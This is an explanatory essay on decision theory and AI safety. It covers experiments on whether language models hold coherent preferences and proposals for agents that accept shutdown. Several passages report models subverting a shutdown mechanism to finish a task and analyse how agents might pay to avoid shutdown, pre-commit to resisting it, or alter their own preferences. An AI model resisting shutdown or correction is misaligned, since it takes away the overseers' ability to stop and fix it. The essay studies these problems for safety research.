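In his framework, an agent's power is the set of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. Real options can rarely be compared this way, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with the other three at 1/6 each.

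| The agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please would rather favour the best. Tarsney uses such cases to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. He thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. This may tell us little about future agents if they face many rivals and large risks.

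Incomplete preferences would not necessarily prevent power-seeking. An agent that follows the unanimity rule for several utility functions would also choose a more powerful position if that position offered a lottery that was better, on every function, than anything available in the alternative.

If we treat all outcomes alike, our predictions depend on how we divide them up. Suppose an agent can either take outcome Z or keep a choice between X and Y. If there are no ties, each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it keeps the choice with probability 2/3. If we describe X and Y as a single outcome, the probability falls to 1/2. The Laplace rule depends on the list of states in the same way, although here the ignorance is ours, about what the agent prefers. Tarsney's result about positions that offer strictly more lotteries avoids this problem because it does not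 require treating all outcomes alike.

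## What tests of language models show

Theory does not settle how coherent advanced AI systems will be, but researchers can measure the coherence of existing ones. Most studies use language models. Experimenters ask a model to choose between many pairs of options and check whether a utility function fits its answers.

### How *Utility Engineering* measured preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair in their sample, they asked which outcome the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter whichever outcome it labels, and then calculated the share of answers that favoured each outcome.

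The study covered 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

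P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

| Property | How they measured it | Result as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How consistently the model picks the same outcome across repetitions and orders | Rises |
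| Transitivity | How often three sampled outcomes form a cycle | Falls below 1% for the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | How often the fitted utilities predict the model's preferred outcome | Rises |
| Expected utility | Average difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes | Falls |
| Utility maximization | How often the model names its highest-utility option in answer to an open question | Rises above 60% for the largest models |

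The researchers measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as the models get larger.

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The low rate of cycles is less impressive than this baseline suggests, because a random triple from such a varied list often contains easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid. Cycles are more common when the options are similar. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge competing answers to the same question, and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

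Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the rankings do not depend on one particular prompt, though the correlation between average utilities can be high even if many choices between options with similar utilities change.

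### What forced choice hides

A more serious problem is that the completeness measure doesn't measure completeness. An agent that is indifferent between many outcomes has complete preferences, but it would score low if it chose among those outcomes at random. An agent with many preferential gaps would score high if it always settled them by a fixed habit, such as choosing the alphabetically first outcome. The prompt accepts only "A" or "B", so a model that has a gap cannot report it.

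Some answers suggest that a model has no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. For close choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as the model's way of expressing indifference. In support, they show that utilities predict choices much better if one counts "always A" as a 50–50 split.

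That result supports the claim that the model has no strict preference in these cases, but indifference and a preferential gap would explain it equally well. The amounts in the car example are too far apart to distinguish the two, because a large enough improvement can decide the choice in either case. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in an orchestra might still choose law if the firm tripled its offer.

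A sweetening test would use a smaller improvement. It would first check that GPT-4o takes $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders, then offer it $3,100 or the car. If it takes the money in both orders, its earlier answers are consistent with indifference. If it still answers "A" each time, it has either a gap in its preferences or intransitive indifference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains how the test distinguishes indifference from incommensurability in AI agents, but no published study seems to have run it on a language model.

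The good fit of the Thurstonian model cannot replace this test, because the model can represent a gap as noise. Suppose the mean utilities are 3 for $3,000, 3.1 for $3,100 and 3 for the car, with standard deviations of 0.02 for each sum of money and 1 for the car. The formula then predicts that GPT-4o will choose $3,100 over $3,000 more than 99.9% of the time, but $3,100 over the car only 54% of the time. GPT-4o would then fail the sweetening test, even though the fitted model gives every outcome a single mean utility.

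Adding a third answer, such as "no preference", would help only partly, since it could mean either indifference or a gap in preferences. Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an observer who assumes complete preferences, because the person may choose differently each time. The result concerns people whose choices developers use to train AI systems, but researchers studying the systems themselves could make the same mistake.

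### One ranking or several

More recent models also give answers that a utility function predicts well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They asked about policies and about saving the lives of animals and of people from different countries and religions. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, with accuracy ranging from 93.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 95.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus.

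The choices that a ranking fails to predict may still follow a pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such a pattern in seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers used four wordings, both orders of the options, and random labels.

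Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking plus random noise satisfy the condition if the noise has the same distribution for every option. In nearly all cases, they found more violations than such noise could explain, and the result held when they analysed each wording and order separately.

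They propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. The combined answers can then be intransitive, just as a company board can vote in a cycle even though each member has a consistent ranking. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. The number of rankings needed varied widely. For the runaway car, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

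However, this does not refute the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. The car example violates strong stochastic transitivity even though it has a single set of mean utilities. The Thurstonian model does rule out cycles of majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give one such cycle, from GPT-OSS 20B, but this is weak evidence because 50 items form 19,600 triples. The single-ranking models in their prediction comparison also assumed that all items were equally noisy, so a single ranking with uneven noise might predict as well as the mixture.

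Multiple rankings don't always reflect multiple values. City populations are a matter of fact, but DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes answered as though Denver were the third-largest city on the list and sometimes as though it were the 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities.

If the mixture explanation is right, a model's answers as a whole can fail the sweetening test even though each of its utility functions gives a complete ranking. Suppose a model has one utility function that strongly favours law and another that strongly favours the orchestra, and selects one at random for each answer. It will choose law half the time, and a small raise won't change this. It will choose consistently only when both functions agree, as under the unanimity rule.

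An earlier study, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), also found some support for mixtures. It had ten Llama models choose between gambles, then compared the hypothesis that a model's majority choices never form a cycle with the hypothesis that its choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings. The mixture hypothesis better explained the choices of most models. Violations of either hypothesis were rare and occurred only in chat and instruct versions, which developers had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both. The study therefore gives no sign that the extra training made preferences more coherent, though these models are now old.

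Asking models for amounts can reveal further inconsistencies that a test recording only "A" or "B" might miss. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), models estimated how much a person would pay for various items. A model that estimates $30 for one item and $20 for another should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

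### Gambles with known probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow expected utility by asking them to compare lotteries with ordinary outcomes. The prompt stated the probabilities for some lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, but the model had to infer them for others. For example, under expected utility, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. In both cases, more capable models came closer to expected utility. For the inferred probabilities, the correlation between a model's error and its MMLU score was −0.68.

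This isn't a direct test of independence. The fitted utilities come from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from its preferences over lotteries. The two need not match, even for a perfect expected utility maximizer. A small average error could also hide systematic violations in particular cases, such as the one Allais described.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes more recent models, which chose between a gamble and a sure amount.

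| Model | Took the gamble when it had the higher expected value | Took the gamble when it had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-4o mini took the gamble 53.6% of the time even when its expected value was lower. When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure amount. The first five models therefore behaved much like slightly risk-averse expected utility maximizers. But many theories that violate independence would recommend the same choices when one option is clearly better on average. A stricter test would use both pairs of lotteries from Allais's case.

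Other results fit expected utility less well. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that, in a betting task, all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did. An agent that weights outcomes by distorted probabilities generally violates independence. However, the estimate depends on the formula the researchers used to describe the choices. The wording of a problem may also affect what models choose. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and suggests that models may have acquired context-dependent habits of choice from human language.

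### Urns with unknown contents

Tests with known probabilities can't show how a model handles ambiguity, because a maxmin agent also maximizes expected utility when there is a single known distribution. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) therefore tested small open models, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 7B, on a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unstated proportion. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. People are less consistent. According to *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), a review of 39 Ellsberg experiments found that a median of 59% of participants were averse to ambiguity.

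These choices fit maxmin expected utility. If the unknown urn could contain any mixture, its lowest chance of winning is 0, against 1/2 for the known urn. But expected utility can explain the same preference if the model thinks that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn have the winning colour. The choices rule out this explanation only if the model prefers the known urn whichever colour wins. Even then, the model may not be following maxmin, since other rules also favour known chances. The models may also have learned the usual human answer from the many discussions of Ellsberg's urns.

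In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a larger set of urn gambles, along with decisions about insurance claims. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* describes the 30 gambles in the GPT-4o study, which paid from $0 to $3. Eight gave the exact number of balls of each colour, 12 gave limits for some colours, and the other 10 were more ambiguous. Helzner estimated how closely each model's choices followed expected utility and whether this changed with temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. He detected an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task.

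The gambles resemble Ellsberg's, but this was not a test of ambiguity aversion, and *From Insurance to Urns* warns against treating it as one. Helzner's statistical model assumes that the agent has a single probability distribution and makes random errors. If an agent always made both of Ellsberg's typical choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", the model's best fit would treat red and black as equally likely and each choice as a coin toss. A consistent maxmin agent would therefore appear to choose at random. Helzner notes that maxmin would require a different method of estimation.

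Setting limits on the number of balls of each color could provide a better test. Suppose an urn has 100 balls, of which between 20 and 60 are black and the rest are white. The agent first chooses between a bet on black and a known 30% chance of the same prize. It then chooses between a bet on white and a known 50% chance. A maxmin agent takes the known chance both times, because the lowest chances are 20% for black and 40% for white. An expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer both known chances, because it would have to assign black a probability below 0.3 and white a probability below 0.5, and the two must add up to 1.

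Probabilities are also unknown when an agent must learn them from experience. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared the risky choices of 20 models when the prompt stated the odds and when the models had to learn them from past results. They also ran a matching experiment with people. Reasoning models and conversational models chose differently, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be an important cause. Results from one kind of model may therefore not apply to the other.

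The evidence doesn't establish that any language model follows maxmin expected utility, or that any handles ambiguity as expected utility theory requires. There seems to be no published Ellsberg experiment on the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### From answers to actions

Coherence arguments concern what agents do, whereas most of these experiments record models' answers about what they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' stated preferences affect the quality of their work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. In the prompt, they described a competition and told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome in the top third in one version of the prompt and in the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language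 models then compared the two pieces of work blind.

The panel preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays changed this.

The models could produce better work. When told how important it was to do well, they produced work that the panel preferred 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its work. When success would fund something harmful, the panel preferred the model's work to work for a competition with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time.

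Zhou and Ackerman conclude that reported preferences do not act as incentives in the way that desires do for people and animals. This is convincing for the tasks they studied, but it doesn't show that the preferences have no effect on behaviour. A model may write equally well unless the prompt asks for more effort, and still act on its preferences when it can choose an outcome directly. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found this kind of difference, with models' advice about donations matching their preferences but mixed or absent effects on task performance. Neither result necessarily extends to the strongest models, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test because of the cost.

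A money pump would test more directly whether incoherent preferences cause losses, but there seems to be no published attempt to run one on a language model. The cycles in the studies above don't show that one would work. *Utility Engineering* sampled its answers independently, so the model could not take earlier choices into account. In a real series of trades, the model's context could include what it had already given up, and it might refuse to complete the cycle. It might also make trades that it would reject if asked about them separately. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the model something useful for its task, offer the trades in sequence and vary whether the model is told what offers are coming.

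## Building agents with gaps or worst-case rules

If coherence arguments don't force advanced agents to maximize expected utility, developers could build agents that don't. They might do this to keep agents from resisting shutdown. People may want to switch off an agent whose goals turn out to be bad, but most goals give an agent a reason to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

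### A gap between longer and shorter runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have ordinary preferences between runs of equal length but no preference between runs of different lengths. A run is everything that happens until someone shuts the agent down. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

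Indifference between runs of different lengths would not stop an agent from paying to influence when it is shut down. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user is indifferent between a one-hour run that earns $5 and a two-hour run that earns $8. If a new customer raises the $8 to $9, the agent prefers the longer run and will pay up to a dollar to avoid early shutdown. If a customer leaves and the $8 falls to $7, it will pay to be shut down early. Making the agent indifferent between every one-hour run and every two-hour run would not work either. It would then be indifferent between one-hour runs that earn $5 and $6 and the same two-hour run, so by transitivity it would be indifferent between $5 and $6 and have no reason to earn more.

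With a gap, the agent can prefer $6 to $5 in one hour and still have no preference between either and the two-hour run, even if the latter earns a million dollars. (Intransitive indifference would lead to the same choices, but Thornley counts every tie that survives a sweetening as a gap.)

### Why the gap should prevent resistance

An agent that chooses at random between run lengths might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces a choice between fixed lengths. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, because no evidence could ever raise a probability of zero. Its options are therefore lotteries over the same lengths.

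Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if you have no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Together with the gaps, this assumption implies a condition he calls Neutrality, under which the agent chooses X over Y if X is better given some run length and at least as good given every other. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

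| | Paperclips if shut down after step 1 | Paperclips if shut down after step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip for either length.

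This is dominance reasoning with run lengths in place of states, and such reasoning can fail when the agent's choice affects which state occurs. Suppose someone asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windscreen is smashed, you are $10 better off if you refuse, but refusing makes a smashed windscreen more likely. Thornley answers that you should pay because you prefer losing $10 to having a smashed windscreen, whereas his agent has no such preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

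With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent adds up its expected utility given each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. It can therefore still invest. If it can earn $1 now or $3 in the second step, investing totals 0 + 3 = 3 across the two lengths and taking the dollar totals 1 + 1 = 2, so it invests.

Such an agent has complete preferences over the options it will meet in use, but it violates independence. Suppose lottery X gives an 80% chance of a one-step run worth 1 and a 20% chance of a two-step run worth 6. Lottery Y gives a 20% chance of a one-step run worth 1 and an 80% chance of a two-step run worth 5. The agent prefers X, because the one-step runs are equal and 6 is more than 5. Mixing each lottery evenly with a two-step run worth 1 changes the average value of a two-step run to (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 ≈ 1.8 for X and (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 ≈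 2.8 for Y, so the agent prefers the mixture containing Y.

### When a neutral agent still causes trouble

Thornley's proof covers only situations where some way of allowing shutdown is better than resisting it given one trajectory length and no worse given any other. He thinks this is almost always true because resisting uses up resources. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch. Installing several separate switches would guard against this.

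A harder exception arises if surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent expects 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and reaches the second step. Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and an agent that adds up its utilities will resist, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort to resist. This reply holds only if the agent has such an option and draws that inference.

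Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance that it is shut down before earning the $100 from 1% to 99%. A neutral agent steals because stealing leaves it with more money in either case: $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down, and $102 rather than $101 if it isn't. Yet the expected total is $100 for honest work and only $3 for stealing. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act does irreversible damage.

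### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called DReST. The agent faces the same problem many times in a row, without being able to observe or remember which run lengths it chose before. Each time, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where c is the value it collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, let λ be 0.9 and suppose the agent chose the short run in its first two attempts. On the third, a perfect short run earns 0.9 and a perfect long run earns about 1.11. The agent should therefore vary its choice, but it can't simply alternate because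 it doesn't know what it did before. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this method to neural networks that collect coins in small grid worlds and to two language models. The experiments use two scores:

- Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an even split.
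- Usefulness is the share of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

In the grid worlds, the agent could press a button that delayed shutdown. The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 on unfamiliar grids for two training algorithms, PPO and A2C, compared with 0 for agents trained with an ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 for both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 with the ordinary reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the grid-world agents as near-optimal on both measures, which seems too favorable given these scores.

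Cullen and colleagues trained the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts that offered a better and a worse result for each of two run lengths. Both models then split their choices almost evenly between the two better results on new tasks.

A second test of 500 prompts let the models accept a lower score to influence when shutdown would happen. In one, a model writing a speech had a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later with a score of 9. It could reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30% by giving up one point in either case. This would raise its expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

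| Model | Neutrality | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.009 | 0.62 | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.709 | 0.42 | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.0% |

DReST training included no choices of this kind, so the improvement is encouraging. But Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero, and an agent that pays with probability 0.3 at each of ten independent opportunities will pay at least once 97% of the time. The controls also suggest that Llama learned something cruder than Neutrality, because it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so cost nothing or improved its score for each length. Qwen came closer to the predicted pattern.

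### Whether the gaps will last

Even if training produces gaps in an agent's preferences, the agent might later fill them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, model an agent with gaps as a pair of subagents, John and David, who must agree on every trade. From best to worst, John ranks pizza toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and can't trade it directly for pepperoni, they are stuck with it, although both prefer pepperoni.

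Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, without gaps. Suppose each subagent assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to its first, second and third choices, the anchovy offer is certain, and the pepperoni offer follows with probability 0.8. The contract raises John's expected utility from 1 to 1.6 and David's from 0 to 1.2. If the probability of the pepperoni offer were below 0.5, the contract would make John worse off and he would not sign.

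Thornley replies that the argument considers only agents that veto trades without looking ahead. An agent that plans ahead and follows his policy against money pumps can make both trades without a contract. It only has to judge the whole plan better than keeping mushroom, which it is under both utility functions. If the agent were later offered anchovy with no prospect of pepperoni, it would still have no preference, so the gap would remain.

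*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives formal conditions under which an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids courses of action that foreseeably leave it worse off. The agent represents its future as a decision tree and chooses a plan only if it prefers no other available plan. There are always some options between which it has no preference and the rule doesn't force a choice. The result holds for trees of any size, but it is relative to what the agent knows, and the agent must be able to keep to its plan.

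A critic of Petersen's rule objects that it only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. This is partly right, but acting on a plan doesn't require the agent to give anything up to get one run length rather than another. Thornley rules out such sacrifices with an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from having preference gaps.

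Even with that assumption, Thornley concedes that a neutral agent may commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent will earn 2 in its first two steps and will then learn, with equal probability, whether a third step would earn 3 or nothing. If the news is bad, it will certainly reach the third step. If the news is good, it has an 80% chance of being shut down first, but it can build a robot beforehand that reduces this to 20%. The robot raises the average value of a three-step run from 2.5 to 3.3, while a two-step run is still worth 2. The agent builds the robot if doing so doesn't reduce its earnings, but not if it reduces them by more than about 0.42 whatever the run length.

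Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies when an agent judges trades one at a time, expects to gain from a contract and can make it binding. An agent that plans ahead doesn't need their contract, but it can still have incentives to make commitments. Neither side's result covers further training, which could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences regardless of what the agent would choose.

### An assistant that is unsure what people want

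Benavoli and colleagues argue in a December 2025 paper that AI safety requires uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities (utilities under which no amount of one good makes up for another). They start from an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but must learn that utility from the person's choices. The robot has a proposal and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the proposal or switches the robot off.

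Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the robot thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person. Carrying it out has an expected utility of 1. If the person always decides correctly, deferring has an expected utility of 5, because the person allows the proposal if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring has an expected utility of 5 − 9e, which is better than acting immediately when e is below 4/9.

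A robot that is certain the proposal is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by deferring. It is therefore willing to defer only if the person never makes mistakes and asking doesn't reduce its payoff. Benavoli and colleagues prove corresponding results for a robot that learns from noisy choices. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to accept supervision, but not a sufficient one if people make too many mistakes.

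A person with incomplete preferences may not rank the proposal against doing nothing, and the robot may mistake this gap for error. If it concludes that e is 1/2, it values deferring at only 0.5 and acts on its own. Benavoli and colleagues therefore model people's choices as reflecting several utility functions, so that the robot can learn to distinguish a gap from a mistake. Thornley's proposal, by contrast, puts the gaps in the agent's preferences.

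The third requirement concerns explicit instructions to shut down. If disobeying subtracts 100 from the robot's utility, the robot will disobey for a task worth 101, and any finite penalty has the same problem. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving the instruction lexical priority, which means the robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. These preferences violate continuity. They must also depend on the instruction, so that the robot favours staying on when the person asks it to.

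Lexical priority works well when the robot knows which options obey. When it doesn't know, a robot that compares the probability of obeying first will give up the whole task to raise that probability by one in a billion. Since two options rarely have exactly the same probability, the task might almost never affect its choice. A designer could have the robot ignore small differences in probability, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

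Outside this framework, safety doesn't always require all three features. Thornley's agent doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences or give shutdown lexical priority, because it doesn't accept shutdown for the person's sake.

### Learning for the worst case

Other designs deal with ignorance about the world rather than about human preferences. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, which is unrealistic for an agent in a world more complex than itself. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, weakens this assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent evaluates its policies by their worst case within each set, as in maxmin expected utility.

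Suppose an agent earns 1 for each digit it guesses correctly in a long series of zeros and ones. One hypothesis is that every second digit is 0, with no restriction on the others. If it is true, an agent that guesses 0 in those places and tosses a fair coin elsewhere will average at least 0.75 per digit, however complicated the other digits are.

A simple learner can achieve nearly as much without knowing which of N such hypotheses is true. At each step, it follows a surviving hypothesis that predicts the next digit, and discards that hypothesis if the prediction is wrong. If there is none, it tosses a coin. It can make at most N − 1 mistakes by following false hypotheses, so over T digits its expected average falls short of the true hypothesis's guarantee by at most (N − 1)/T. This assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, that the digits don't depend on the coin tosses, and that no mistake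 does lasting damage.

Infra-Bayesianism also avoids the changes of plan that ordinary maxmin agents make. In the example with Ellsberg's urn, the maxmin agent wanted to pay $10 to swap the black contract for the red one once it learned that the ball wasn't yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts what each prior implied for the case of a yellow ball. Keeping the black contract then scores about $67, while the plan to switch scores about $23 in the worst case, so the agent keeps it. The updating rule thus builds in the resolute agent's behaviour.

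Robust reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to agents trained in simulators. The designer specifies a range of ways the real world might differ from the simulator, and the agent learns the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that range. If the real world lies within the range, the policy's expected reward will be at least this worst-case value.

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a successful trip and −20 for a breakdown. The long route is always worth 4. On the short route, the robot breaks down with probability q, so that route is worth 10 − 30q on average. If the designer allows q to be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the short route is worth at least 5.5 and the robot takes it. But if q is really 0.3, that minimum doesn't hold and the route is worth only 1. If the designer raises the upper limit to 0.4 to be safe, the short route's worst case falls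 to −2, so the robot takes the long route. If q is really 0.1, the robot then earns 3 less per trip than it would average on the short route. It also never learns this, because it won't try a route whose worst case is below 4. An infra-Bayesian agent could avoid this by treating different ranges of q as separate hypotheses and testing them.

### What each design gives up

| Design | Axiom given up | Intended benefit | Main cost |
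|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley's neutral agent | Completeness between run lengths, and independence in use | Doesn't pay to avoid shutdown | Ignores how its acts affect the risk of shutdown |
| Assistant uncertain about one human utility function | None | Defers to people | Stops deferring if people seem to err too often |
| Assistant that allows for several human utility functions | Completeness | Doesn't mistake gaps for errors | May leave several options permissible |
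| Lexical priority for shutdown | Continuity | No task can outweigh an instruction to shut down | Tiny risks of disobedience can override the task |
| Worst-case learner | Independence | A guaranteed minimum if the true environment is in the set | Excessive caution if the set is too wide |

Thornley's agents and worst-case learners both violate independence, so Gustafsson's money pump for that axiom challenges both. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of such pumps might lead his agents to change their own preferences and then resist shutdown. He expects this to be difficult for them and to take a lot of resources. He also argues that a neutral agent would choose the way to do it that takes the fewest resources, which would probably be obvious enough for people to notice and shut the agent down.
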